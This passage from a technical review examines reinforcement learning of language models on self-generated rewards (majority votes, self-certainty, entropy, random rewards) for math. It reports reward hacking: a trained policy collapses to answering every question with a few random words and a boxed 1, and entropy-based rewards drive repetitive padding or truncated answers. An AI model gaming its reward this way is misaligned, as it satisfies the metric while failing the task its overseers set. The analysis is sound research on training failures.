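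To see what happens without leaked questions, Wu, Zhang and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. They call the result RandomCalculation. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems with five arithmetic operations each, kept 300 for validation, and repeated this with ten operations. Since the answers are long decimals that a model almost never matches exactly, the correct reward gave partial credit. For an output $a$ and a true answer $b$ it was

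$$r = 1 - \tfrac12\min(|a-b|,\,1) - \tfrac12\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+10^{-6}},\,1\right)$$

The model improved steadily with this reward. Random and wrong-majority rewards gave small, unstable gains at best, and these mostly disappeared on the ten-operation problems. Reversing the correct reward quickly ruined the model's performance.

Memorized answers probably don't fully explain Qwen's gains from random rewards, although Wu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that these rewards help it retrieve such answers rather than bring out its reasoning habits. Shao, Li and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which requires at least a remembered method. When they rewrote the story around the numbers, the model stopped writing code, so its method seems closely tied to familiar wording.

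*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) goes further and claims to identify the layers that switch the model from reasoning to recall. However, it counts a question as leaked whenever the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This assumes much of what needs proving, because a model that had learned something would produce the same pattern.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues ran the clean-data experiment with random, reversed and wrong-majority rewards, but not with an ordinary majority vote or a certainty reward. The experiment shows that uninformative rewards don't work on fresh arithmetic. It leaves open whether self-generated rewards do, because votes and certainty can carry information about which solutions are right.

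### How good was the model before training?

In 2025 Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including *Spurious Rewards* and three on confidence rewards. They compared each paper's starting scores with Qwen's official figures or with standardized evaluations by other researchers. Most of the papers understated the starting model's score, which made the size of the gain unclear. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when properly tested.

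Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gains are easy to mistake for learning. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that the official chat template, the fixed text that normally surrounds a question, sharply lowers the model's accuracy. Much of its apparent learning on MATH-500 is a return to the accuracy it reaches without the template. The Spurious Rewards team's *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that using meaningless placeholder text as the prompt raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, almost as much as 300 steps of training with rewards assigned by coin flip.

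The choice of starting score can change the conclusion. If Shao, Li and colleagues had started from the 64.8% that EMPO's developers measured, the gain from coin-flip rewards would have been 6.0 points instead of 21.4, and the gain from majority-answer rewards would have been 11.7 instead of 27.1. This subtraction is only a rough guide, because a better prompt might raise the trained model's score too. Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers and did not rerun the trained models, so their analysis shows that the gains are uncertain, not that they are zero. The 5.7-point difference between majority-answer and coin-flip rewards doesn't depend on the starting score, so it is a better measure of what the votes contributed than either gain.

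### Learning to finish and format an answer

A model gets no credit if it solves a problem but leaves out the box around its answer, or if it runs out of space before reaching the answer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, separated these failures from wrong answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with Intuitor's self-certainty reward and sorted its solutions to the MATH-500 problems.

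| Training steps | Right, in the correct format | Right, in the wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

After 20 steps the model got credit for 28 more answers, although it had actually found two fewer. By step 40 even the score with formatting counted was back where it began. (The paper gives 235 right answers for that step, but its own breakdown shows that 235 is the number of wrong ones.)

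The same researchers give examples of a model that solved a problem and then failed to stop. In one, Qwen3-1.7B was asked for a product of sines and reached the correct value, 9/256, after about 2,900 tokens. It then turned to a possible check using complex numbers and hit the length limit. After 40 steps of training on token entropy, it solved the same problem in a short response and boxed the answer. This change is useful, but the model could already solve the problem before the training.

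If this explains most of the gain, models that already follow instructions well should gain little. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found that one such model got worse. Qwen2.5-3B rose from 52.4% to 58.3% on MATH-500 after 20 training steps with self-certainty as the reward, but its instruction-tuned version fell from 63.6% to 62.1% on MATH-500 and from 86.0% to 82.1% on GSM8K. Before this training, the instruction-tuned version already scored higher on both tests than the base model did after it.

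They attribute the contrast to entropy, since base models start out less certain and have more room to sharpen. To test this, they blended the base and instruction-tuned weights in different proportions and trained each blend. Blends with up to 15% instruction-tuned weights improved substantially, while a blend with 20% barely improved. But adding instruction-tuned weights presumably also improves formatting, so either high entropy or poor formatting could explain why the other blends had more room to improve.

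Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a specialised model, did better for longer, rising from 53.2% to 67.0% on MATH-500 over 80 steps of self-certainty training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues credit its prior knowledge of mathematics. But its GSM8K scores, which jumped from 26.5% to 74.2% in the first 20 steps, suggest that formatting played a large part here too. A model that could already solve half of the competition problems in MATH-500 could probably also do most of the school arithmetic in GSM8K before training.

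### New ability or more reliable use of old ability?

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is correct, helps to separate the two. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose the model solves one problem 60% of the time and another 10% of the time, and sharpening changes these rates to 100% and zero. Average pass@1 rises from 35% to 50%, but average pass@64 falls from almost 100% to 50% because the model no longer solves the second problem. A method that taught the model new mathematics should also raise pass@k at large $k$, because the model would find solutions it almost never found before.

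Yue and colleagues (2025), cited by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, found that training with rewards from an answer key raised pass@1 in mathematics and code, but not pass@k when k was large. If such rewards mostly make existing solutions more reliable, it would be surprising if rewards based on the model's own votes or confidence did more.

There are two reasons not to treat this as settled. First, when $k$ is very large, a model can succeed by lucky guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a thousand random guesses would include the right answer about 63% of the time. Second, on RandomCalculation, training with the correct reward raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score above the starting model's best-of-16 score. Reinforcement learning can apparently extend what a model can do, at least in long arithmetic, but in that experiment it needed a correct reward.

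### Which gains survive?

Some of the reported gains are on models without Qwen's Python habit. TTRL raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on MATH-500 by 15 points, and Intuitor gave OLMo-2 nearly the same gain as training with an answer key. These results are hard to reconcile with those of Shao, Li and colleagues, who mostly found no gain from TTRL outside the Qwen family and none from training OLMo with majority answers. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes conflicting conclusions like these to model–task alignment, roughly how well a model already suits the task. Better formatting could also explain some of the Llama and OLMo gains.

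Results on uncontaminated competition problems give less evidence that the model learned mathematics. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than all the models that Shao, Li and colleagues trained, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did clearly better when trained with the answer key than with the other rewards, which changed its score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. In *No Free Lunch*, token-entropy training raised Qwen3-4B's score on AIME 2025 from 50.0% to 61.5% after 20 steps, but the score fell to 42.3% after 40. The spacing of the scores suggests that the model answered three more questions correctly at step 20, then five fewer at step 40 than at step 20.

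Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, make the cleanest comparison with a random reward. They trained Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps and changed only the reward. Its MATH-500 score rose by 4.75 points with the answer key, by 4.65 with a separate 27-billion-weight judge, and by 0.65 with a coin flip, which is within the noise. So random rewards don't raise every Qwen model's score, and a reward computed without the answers can match an answer key.

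This result calls for caution because Agnihotri and Kapoor work for FuturixAI, which made the judge, and they trained with each reward only once. A hundred steps may also be too few for a coin-flip reward to take effect, since the smaller Qwen2.5-Math model in *Spurious Rewards* began to benefit only after that point. More importantly for self-training, the judge is a frozen model about 15 times the size of the policy, and they calibrated it on 1,024 answers already marked right or wrong, so we can infer little from its success about rewards that a model generates for itself.

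After training with the judge, the policy solved 31 problems that the starting model had missed in all four attempts, and lost 15 that it had solved before. With the coin flip, it gained 25 and lost 22. Most of the newly solved problems in either run could be luck, because a policy that solves a problem 20% of the time still misses it four times in a row 41% of the time. The net gains, 16 problems with the judge and 3 with the coin flip, are more informative.

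### What a convincing gain would need

A persuasive experiment would compare the self-generated reward with a random reward, a reward for correct formatting and a reward based on an answer key, using the same model and number of training steps. The RENT experiments included the formatting comparison and the Intuitor experiments included the answer-key comparison, but neither comparison is enough alone. The starting model should be tested with the prompt and settings that suit it best, and correct answers should count even if they are in the wrong format. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) adds that the models need equal budgets at test time, and that training can make a model guess confidently where it used to answer "I don't know". These guesses can raise the score even if the model has learned nothing new.

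The questions should be newer than the model, and the gain should appear in at least two model families. If the claim is that the model gained new ability rather than reliability, pass@k must also rise at values of $k$ large enough to find rare solutions but too small for guessing to work.

The test also has to be big enough. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) found that pass@1 could vary by 5 to 15 points between random seeds with no change to the model, and that different hardware could shift AIME scores by up to 8 points. It recommends averaging at least ten runs on small tests. Averaging reduces the luck of individual samples, but the AIME still has only 30 questions. RENT's 16-point gain on AIME 2024 amounts to about five questions, and Qwen2.5 models may have been trained on some of the 30.

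## Why does the training strengthen what the model already prefers?

A model's preferred answer is the one it gives the highest probability, whether or not it is correct. A majority vote usually selects that answer. The reward then makes the answer more probable, so it is more likely to win the next vote. A theorem by He and colleagues formalizes this loop and accounts for much of the early gain from self-generated rewards, but not for later losses.

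### What one update does to the odds

The argument starts from a training objective that includes a KL penalty. For a single problem, the ideal update moves to the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)$$

where $\pi_k$ is the policy before the update and $\beta$ sets the cost of moving away from it. Setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero, while keeping the total probability at 1, gives

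$$\pi_{k+1}(y) = \frac{\pi_k(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The majority-vote reward is 1 or 0, so the update multiplies the probability of every solution that ends in the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, and dividing by $Z$ then shrinks everything in proportion. If $p_k$ is the total probability of the majority answer, its odds change by a fixed factor:

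$$\frac{p_{k+1}}{1-p_{k+1}} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}$$

Suppose the most common answer to a problem has probability 0.40, a second answer has 0.30, and many rare answers share the remaining 0.30. With $\beta = 1$, each update multiplies the odds of the most common answer by $e$, about 2.72.

| Updates | Most common answer | Second answer | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
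| 1 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Three updates raise accuracy on this problem from 40% to 93% if the most common answer is right, but reduce it from 30% to 3% if the second most common answer is right instead.

In this example, accuracy rises more when the majority answer is right than it falls when the majority answer is wrong, because the right answer had a probability of only 0.30 to lose. On a set of problems that all started with these probabilities, long training would raise average accuracy if more than a third of the majority answers were right. This helps explain how training on votes can improve a model that is wrong most of the time.

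The odds keep multiplying because the penalty in each update is based on distance from the latest policy. If it were always based on distance from the starting model, the probability of the most common answer would level off at 0.64, however long the training lasted. In practice, such penalties are too weak to keep that probability usefully low. With the coefficient $\beta = 0.04$ from *DeepSeekMath*, $e^{1/\beta}$ is about 72 billion, so the most common answer would still end up with almost all the probability.

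### The convergence theorem

He and colleagues prove that the probability of the majority answer approaches 1 under two assumptions: the majority answer never changes during training, and each update raises its probability. A real update covers only part of the distance to the ideal policy, which they write as

$$p_{k+1} = p_k + \eta_k\,(p^*_{k+1} - p_k)$$

where $p^*_{k+1}$ is the probability after an ideal update and $\eta_k$ is the fraction of the distance covered. The proof needs that fraction to stay above some fixed minimum. This is stronger than the assumption as they first state it, since a probability could go on rising by ever smaller amounts and level off well below 1.

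The convergence is geometric, so the combined probability of all the other answers eventually shrinks by a constant factor at each update. For ideal updates, this factor is $e^{-1/\beta}$, or 0.37 when $\beta = 1$. In the table, the combined probability falls from 0.60 to 0.36, 0.17 and then 0.07, which gives factors of 0.59, 0.47 and 0.41, approaching 0.37.

The limiting policy always gives the majority answer, but it can still reach that answer in different ways. Solutions that end in the majority answer keep their original relative probabilities, so one that was three times as likely as another remains three times as likely.

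To check the assumptions, He and colleagues trained on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 votes at each step. The majority answers started with 7% to 15% of the votes and had 18% to 40% after ten steps and at least 98.5% after fifty. Each remained the most common answer throughout. The setup favoured the theorem, because chance had little effect with so many votes and no other problem was changing the weights.

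### Can the favourite lose its lead?

*PowerFlow* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that the majority answer stays the same when a policy trains on a single problem and learns from the average result of many votes. For any vote count in which a rival beats the favourite answer, the count with their two totals swapped is more likely, because each sample is more likely to be the favourite than the rival. The favourite therefore wins more often and earns more reward on average, so its lead grows until it has all the probability.

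He and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover actual training, which uses one sampled vote at a time. They normally drew eight solutions per problem. With eight solutions and the starting probabilities in the table, the 0.30 answer gets more votes than the 0.40 answer about 29% of the time, and the two tie another 16% of the time. One full update with $\beta = 1$ after the 0.30 answer wins would raise its probability to 0.54 and make it the new favourite. Real updates are much smaller, so the original favourite usually has time to recover.

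More votes reduce the luck, but slowly when the race is close. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) shows that the number of votes needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the two leading answers, so halving the gap takes four times as many votes. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* gives a bound for problems with only two possible answers. If the favourite has probability $\rho$, the chance that $m$ votes pick the other answer is at most

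$$e^{-2m(\rho - 1/2)^2}$$

If the model gives its favourite answer with probability 0.6, the chance that this answer loses the vote is at most 0.85 with eight votes, which guarantees almost nothing, 0.28 with 64 votes and about one in a billion with 1,024. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes majority-vote training as a race between the leading answers. When those answers are nearly tied, a few early votes could decide which one the training strengthens.

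### Certainty rewards

The same formula applies to any reward. For two solutions $a$ and $b$, an ideal update gives

$$\frac{\pi_{k+1}(a)}{\pi_{k+1}(b)} = \frac{\pi_k(a)}{\pi_k(b)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

so the gap between them widens whenever the more probable solution gets the higher reward. He and colleagues use this property to extend their argument to certainty rewards. It clearly holds when the reward is the probability of the whole solution. EMPO's reward, the share of samples with the same answer, has the corresponding property for answers, but it sharpens more gently. In the example, a majority-vote update multiplies the ratio between the two leading answers by 2.72, while an EMPO update multiplies it by only $e^{0.1}$, about 1.11.

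He et al. sketch a proof of this extension but leave out self-certainty, which depends on how peaked the distribution is at each position, not on which token the policy draws there. The same objection seems to apply to token entropy, although they include it. For both rewards, the evidence for sharpening therefore comes more from experiments than from the proof.

The idea of sharpening is older than this theorem. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, defined it as shifting a model towards the responses that score highest on its own measure of certainty. Their main example uses the starting model's log-probability, $\log \pi_{\text{base}}(y)$, as the reward. Putting this into the update formula gives

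$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{1+1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the update squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. The starting model stays fixed as both scorer and reference, so training squares the probabilities only once. If the current policy were the scorer and reference instead, each round would square them again. After three rounds, a solution that began 1.33 times as likely as another would be 10 times as likely.

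Huang and colleagues accept that a model can't gain new information by learning from itself. They argue that it can still improve because it can easily compute the probability of a given solution, but finding its most probable solution is computationally intractable in the worst case. Training can store the results of that search in the weights, so the model no longer has to draw many samples and pick the best.

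The training works only if the starting model produces its highest-scoring solution often enough for sampling to find it. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient, the average over problems of 1 divided by the probability of that solution. If the probability is 1/100 on every problem, the coefficient is 100. In the worst case, the number of samples needed grows at least in proportion to the coefficient. Their guarantee for a reinforcement-learning version also requires the highest-scoring solution to be more probable than the runner-up by a fixed ratio, because a nearly equal runner-up receives nearly the same reward.

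None of this proves that the most probable solution is right. Huang and colleagues tested this experimentally, with encouraging results. They drew up to 50 responses to each question from each of seven models and kept the most probable one, which often beat the response the model gives when it picks the most likely token at every position.

A model's most probable solution may also lead to an answer that isn't its most probable one. Suppose twelve different solutions reach the right answer, each with probability 0.05, and four reach a wrong one, each with probability 0.10. The right answer has 60% of the probability and should win the vote. Squaring the probabilities gives the right answer a total of 0.03 and the wrong one 0.04, so the wrong answer now has 57%. Rewards based on votes and rewards based on certainty can therefore sharpen the same model towards different answers, particularly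 when there are many ways to solve a problem correctly.

### Training on one problem at a time

He and colleagues looked for sharpening on individual problems. They chose 25 MATH-500 problems at random and trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each for 100 rounds, with eight solutions per round. The reward was a solution's average log-probability per token, so the experiment tests the extension to certainty rewards, not the majority-vote theorem. They tracked each copy's greedy answer, the one it gives when it always takes the most likely next token.

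The greedy answer went from wrong to right on two of the 25 problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in an answer that stayed right or stayed wrong. The outcome depended largely on whether the solution with the highest reward was correct. It usually was on the two problems that improved, but it alternated between right and wrong on the one that got worse.

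The two corrections may be consistent with sharpening, although they look like exceptions. Huang and colleagues prove that greedy decoding is guaranteed to find a model's most probable response only when that response has more than half the probability. A model can therefore give a wrong greedy answer even when its most probable complete solution is right. Training that strengthens this solution will then correct the greedy answer without changing which solution is most probable.

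### Wrong answers that help on other problems

In a follow-up experiment, He and colleagues picked six problems on which the highest-reward solution was mostly wrong, and trained a separate copy of the model on each. As expected, the training strengthened the wrong answers. They then tested the copies on two problems not used in this training, both of which the model had originally answered incorrectly. More surprisingly, the greedy answers to both became correct.

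He and colleagues explain that sharpening carries over to other problems and helps wherever the model's confidence already matches correctness. But they tested this on the same two problems that had improved in the 25-problem experiment, so they already knew that a little sharpening would correct the model's answers to them. This choice made such a result more likely. They also didn't compare the result with training on a random reward, so a general change in how the model writes solutions could have had the same effect.

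*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* found a similar effect in ordinary training, with 256 problems in each batch. All the problems change the same weights, and the researchers estimate that in large batches, a problem's own reward accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. In the first batch, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer, yet the combined update made correct solutions more likely on 82% of those problems. The errors from different wrong labels pointed in unrelated directions and largely cancelled, while the useful parts of the update added up. This can't explain the six single-problem runs, which had no other problems to offset the error.

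The same researchers also tested whether majority answers changed on problems outside the training set. Of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, 66 had a wrong majority answer before training. After 20 training steps, 13 of those 66 had a correct one, about three times as many as sampling luck would produce. Only 4.4% of the majority answers that were correct before training became wrong. The model never trained on these problems, so an account that treats each problem separately can't explain the corrections.

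### A ceiling but not a fall

If majority answers never changed, training would bring accuracy to 100% on every problem where the majority was right and to zero on every other problem. A model with right majorities on 60 problems out of 100 would finish at 60%, its majority-vote accuracy before training. It might briefly score a little higher if the right majorities took over faster than the wrong ones, but further training could not push it below 60%. The theorem therefore predicts that accuracy will rise to a ceiling if the model's votes are more accurate than its single samples.

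Much of the measured gain fits this prediction. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, training on votes raised single-sample accuracy on MATH-500 by 23.7 percentage points, compared with 26.2 for training on the answer key. But it raised the accuracy of the majority answer among 64 samples by only 2.5 points, compared with 9.8 for the answer key. Training on votes mostly made the model give its existing majority answer more reliably, while training on the answer key also corrected many more of the majority answers.

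Some models trained with TTRL, though, have scored well above the ceiling, as the 1.5-billion-weight model did on AMC. In the same comparison by He and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 68.1% after training, while the majority answer from 1,024 samples taken before training scored 50.8%. They label the test as AIME 2024, but the trained score matches the one Zuo and colleagues report for AMC, so the label is probably a mistake. A gain this far above the ceiling is hard to explain unless training turned wrong majorities into right ones.

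Part of the reason may be that the model learns to finish its solutions sooner. When Zuo and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-weight model on the easiest MATH-500 problems, its average solution shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. Solutions were limited to 3,072 tokens, and a model that often reached that limit before answering would lose votes on problems it could solve. Learning to stop sooner in general could therefore change the majority answer on many problems at once.

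Training can also turn a correct majority into a wrong one. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) followed Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the MATH-500 problems that it got wrong at the end of training. Early on, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes on these problems. By the last third of training it won almost none, and problems that had gone wrong rarely recovered. Selecting problems that ended wrong guarantees the poor final result but not the early lead, which shows that the model had a correct majority on many of these problems and lost it.

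Accuracy can fall below the starting majority-vote accuracy, as researchers see in longer runs, only if losses like these occur on many problems. Unlucky votes can cause some of the losses. The weights that problems share can also cause some, and *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) models these weights as a single parameter that affects every problem. He et al. produced an extreme case by computing majority-vote rewards once for 1,024 problems and then making 1,024 updates without taking a new vote. The majority-vote reward reached its maximum, as their formula predicts, while accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC fell to zero.

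## What happens when the training goes on?

Accuracy can also fall in ordinary training, where the majority vote is recomputed from the policy's current answers before every update. Two experiments ran long enough to show this. Shafayat and colleagues trained a model with majority votes on three sets of problems, and He and colleagues compared five self-generated rewards on one model.

### Self-Rewarded Training on three sets of problems

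Shafayat and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 12,000 MATH problems, on 919 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, and on DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, mostly from a website for competition training. Each model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and all 32 were used in the update. Solutions without a readable final answer were not counted in the vote. The researchers also trained the same model with the answer key, and tested every version on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC.

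At its best, training on majority votes roughly doubled the starting model's average score, whichever problem set it used. On the MATH and AIME problems, it also matched the peak score of training with the answer key. On DAPO, the two runs improved together at first. The majority-vote run then peaked between 400 and 600 updates and declined, while the answer-key run kept improving slowly. The best majority-vote score was about 75% of the final answer-key score.

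The doubling calls for caution, as do all results on this model, because it also improves when its rewards are random. The fall is harder to explain away, because the prompt and the tests stayed the same throughout the run.

Each update used 16 problems, so the length of each run is easy to work out.

| Training problems | Updates in one pass | What happened with votes |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 1,087 | peak at 400–600 updates, then collapse |
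| MATH | 750 | collapse after more than two passes, or 1,500 updates |
| AIME 1983–2023 | 57 | no collapse in ten passes, or about 570 updates |

In the DAPO run, the decline began about halfway through the first pass over the problems, so repeated problems can't have caused it. The AIME run ended without collapsing, but it lasted only about as many updates as the DAPO run took to reach its peak, so it might have collapsed if training had continued.

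When accuracy on DAPO began to fall, the majority-vote reward jumped, and so did the KL divergence from the starting model. The model had learned a much easier way to earn the reward. After 1,200 updates, it answered every question the researchers show with a few unrelated words or symbols and a boxed 1. One question asked how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5 (the correct answer is 8). Before training, the model had broken the problem into sensible steps, but afterwards its whole response was the word "espionage", a dash and the boxed 1.

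### Why a constant answer earns full reward

If all 32 solutions to a problem end in 1, then 1 is the majority answer and each solution earns the maximum reward. A policy that always answers 1 therefore earns the maximum reward on any question, including one it has never seen. A policy that tries to solve the problem and reaches the majority answer 60% of the time earns an average reward of only 0.6, even if that answer is correct.

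Shafayat and colleagues conclude that giving the same response to everything is an optimal policy under this reward. A policy that always solves every problem also earns full reward, and so does one that has settled on a different wrong answer for each problem. Since the reward is the same for all three, the outcome depends on which one training reaches first, and learning to write 1 every time is easier than learning to solve hard competition problems every time.

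The convergence theorem doesn't predict this outcome, because it treats each problem separately and has the model settle on its favourite answer to each one. The model comes to give a single answer to all problems because they share weights. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* points out that rewards from every problem reinforce a parameter that favours one value everywhere, whereas only one problem's rewards reinforce a parameter specific to that problem.

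The KL penalty was too weak to prevent the collapse. Suppose the starting model gives 1 as the final answer in one of every thousand solutions. A policy that writes only those solutions, in their original proportions, has a KL divergence of $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ from the starting model. With the coefficient of 0.001 that Shafayat and colleagues used, the penalty reduces the reward by about 0.007, while going from 60% agreement to complete agreement raises it by 0.4.

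The easiest way for the policy to give the same answer every time would be to write ordinary-looking solutions that end in 1, without any random text.

So the vote allows nonsense but doesn't require it. Nonsense may still benefit the policy, because reasoning about a question can lead to an answer other than 1, and a long solution can reach the 3,072-token limit before it gives any answer. A few stray words followed by a boxed answer avoid both risks.

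### Five rewards on one model

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the same DAPO problems, using GRPO with 64 problems per update, eight solutions per problem and no KL penalty. Each update therefore used 512 solutions, as in Self-Rewarded Training, but one pass through the problems took only about 270 updates.

In the first comparison, training with majority-vote rewards initially led to scores as high as or higher than training with answer-key rewards on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. As training continued, the majority-vote reward kept rising, but test scores fell. Reward accuracy, the share of solutions that get the same reward from the vote as they would from the answer key, fell too.

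Reward accuracy starts high even when many majority answers are wrong, as long as the wrong answers differ from one another. Once all the solutions to a problem agree, they all get a reward of 1, which is correct only if their shared answer is correct. If the policy gives the answer "1" to every problem, and that answer is correct for one problem in a hundred, reward accuracy is 1%.

To test whether poor settings were the cause, He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, the number of solutions per problem, the KL penalty and the number of updates per batch. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. They then combined the most stable choices and trained for longer, but the model still collapsed at around 1,000 updates, or roughly four passes through the problems.

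The comparison of five rewards used separately tuned settings for each. The rewards were majority votes, self-certainty, the probability of the whole solution, the average entropy per token, and the average log-probability per token, which they call trajectory-level entropy. Three patterns emerged:

- With votes and self-certainty, accuracy declined slowly, and neither run collapsed within one pass.
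- With the probability of the whole solution, the answers became too short.
- With either of the entropy rewards, the policy filled its solutions with repeated text.

### What the formulas predict

An idealized example shows how much of this follows from the rewards themselves. Suppose the policy chooses between two tokens at each position and always draws the more likely one. It writes three responses with the same final answer. The first is an ordinary solution of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9. The second is a bare answer of 10 tokens, each also with probability 0.9. The third is the ordinary solution followed by 800 tokens of repetition, each with probability 0.999.

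| Reward | Ordinary solution | Bare answer | Solution with repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole solution | $7 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.35 | $3 \times 10^{-10}$ |
| Average log-probability | −0.105 | −0.105 | −0.022 |
| Negative average entropy | −0.325 | −0.325 | −0.071 |
| Self-certainty | 0.51 | 0.51 | 2.31 |
| Majority vote | same | same | same |

**Answers keep getting shorter.** The probability of a solution is the product of its token probabilities, so every extra token lowers the reward unless the policy is completely certain of it. In the example, leaving out the reasoning multiplies the reward by about 500 million. A long solution could in principle score well, but for a 500-token solution to reach a probability of 0.5, the policy would need to give each token a probability of about 0.9986. For a 10-token response, 0.933 is enough. Short answers make a high reward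 much easier to reach, but they leave no room to work out a hard problem.

He and colleagues suggest correcting this bias with the geometric mean of the token probabilities or with the average log-probability. The two always rank solutions in the same order, because the geometric mean is the exponential of the average log-probability:

$$\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)^{1/T} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

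But the average log-probability was one of the two rewards that led to repetition in their own experiment, so the correction would probably replace one failure with the other.

**Repetition.** The policy can improve an average by adding tokens that score better than the current average. Once a phrase has appeared several times, a language model can predict the next repetition almost perfectly, so each repeated token has very low entropy and a log-probability close to zero. The 800 extra tokens in the example improve both averages by more than three quarters without changing the mathematics. If the reward were the sum over tokens, the same padding would lower it slightly, and training would again favour short answers.

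**Slow decline with votes.** The vote depends only on the final answer, so making a response shorter or longer doesn't directly raise the reward. The policy can raise its reward only by making its answers agree more often, and early in training much of that agreement is on correct answers. This explains why votes avoid the quick failures, but the decline could still speed up later. The comparison covered only one pass, about 270 updates, and the jump on DAPO in Self-Rewarded Training came later than that.

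**Slow decline with self-certainty.** The formula does little to explain why self-certainty declines slowly. Self-certainty is also an average over tokens, and repetition more than quadruples it in the example, so it should fail in the same way as the entropy rewards. He and colleagues attribute its stability to the comparison with a uniform distribution, which they consider less aggressive than maximizing probability directly. Any such difference can't come from the size of the reward, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

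A more likely reason is that self-certainty depends heavily on the thousands of tokens that the policy almost never writes. Differences in self-certainty between two solutions may then have little to do with anything the policy can easily change. This would also fit their observation that self-certainty stayed stable with every number of solutions they tried but brought no significant improvement. It isn't stable with every model, though, as Qwen2.5-3B in *No Free Lunch* had already become less accurate after 40 updates with self-certainty.

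### Random text and falling entropy

The two experiments seem to disagree about the entropy of the text that majority-vote training produces. Shafayat and colleagues describe the collapsed outputs as having very high entropy. In the other experiment, by He and colleagues, training on majority votes lowered entropy faster than training on the answer key did.

Part of the disagreement disappears if the entropy of the answer is separated from the entropy of the text around it. For a solution $y$ that ends in the answer $a$,

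$$H(y) = H(a) + H(y \mid a)$$

The vote rewards the policy only for lowering $H(a)$, the uncertainty about the final answer. It does not directly reward or penalize $H(y \mid a)$, the variety among solutions that share an answer. In the collapsed Self-Rewarded Training model, $H(a)$ was essentially zero because the answer was always 1, while the tokens before it were close to random. A model that wrote orderly reasoning before the same constant answer would have the same $H(a)$ but a much lower $H(y \mid a)$. A constant answer can therefore come with either high or low entropy in the text.

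Timing may explain more of the disagreement. The falling entropy appears while the policy is still solving problems and its solutions are becoming more alike. The random text comes from update 1,200, hundreds of updates after the peak. In a single run, entropy could fall first and then rise sharply once the answer no longer depends on the reasoning. Shafayat and colleagues note that entropy didn't explode in a later run that did not collapse, which implies that it did in the run that collapsed.

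This explanation is plausible but untested. The experiments also differed in the model, the learning algorithm and the KL penalty, and any of these could have affected the text. Measuring the entropy of the reasoning and of the answers separately, from the start of a run until well after its collapse, would show whether the explanation is correct. Nothing needs reconciling for the entropy rewards, because random text would earn a very low reward.

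### Is collapse inevitable?

He et al. conclude that all the methods eventually fail and that tuning affects only how soon they fail. They also make a more careful claim, that collapse is inevitable once the model's confidence no longer matches correctness. This claim is hard to dispute but much weaker, since it leaves open whether confidence must stop matching correctness.

The evidence that training on majority votes can collapse is fairly strong, because three groups of researchers have seen it happen with different models and settings. When Shafayat and colleagues repeated their experiment with Qwen3-14B-Base, the model also collapsed on DAPO, though it stayed stable on MATH and gave mixed results on the AIME problems. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that the accuracy of the majority answer fell sharply during majority-vote training on MATH for three more models, with 1.7, 3 and 8 billion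 weights.

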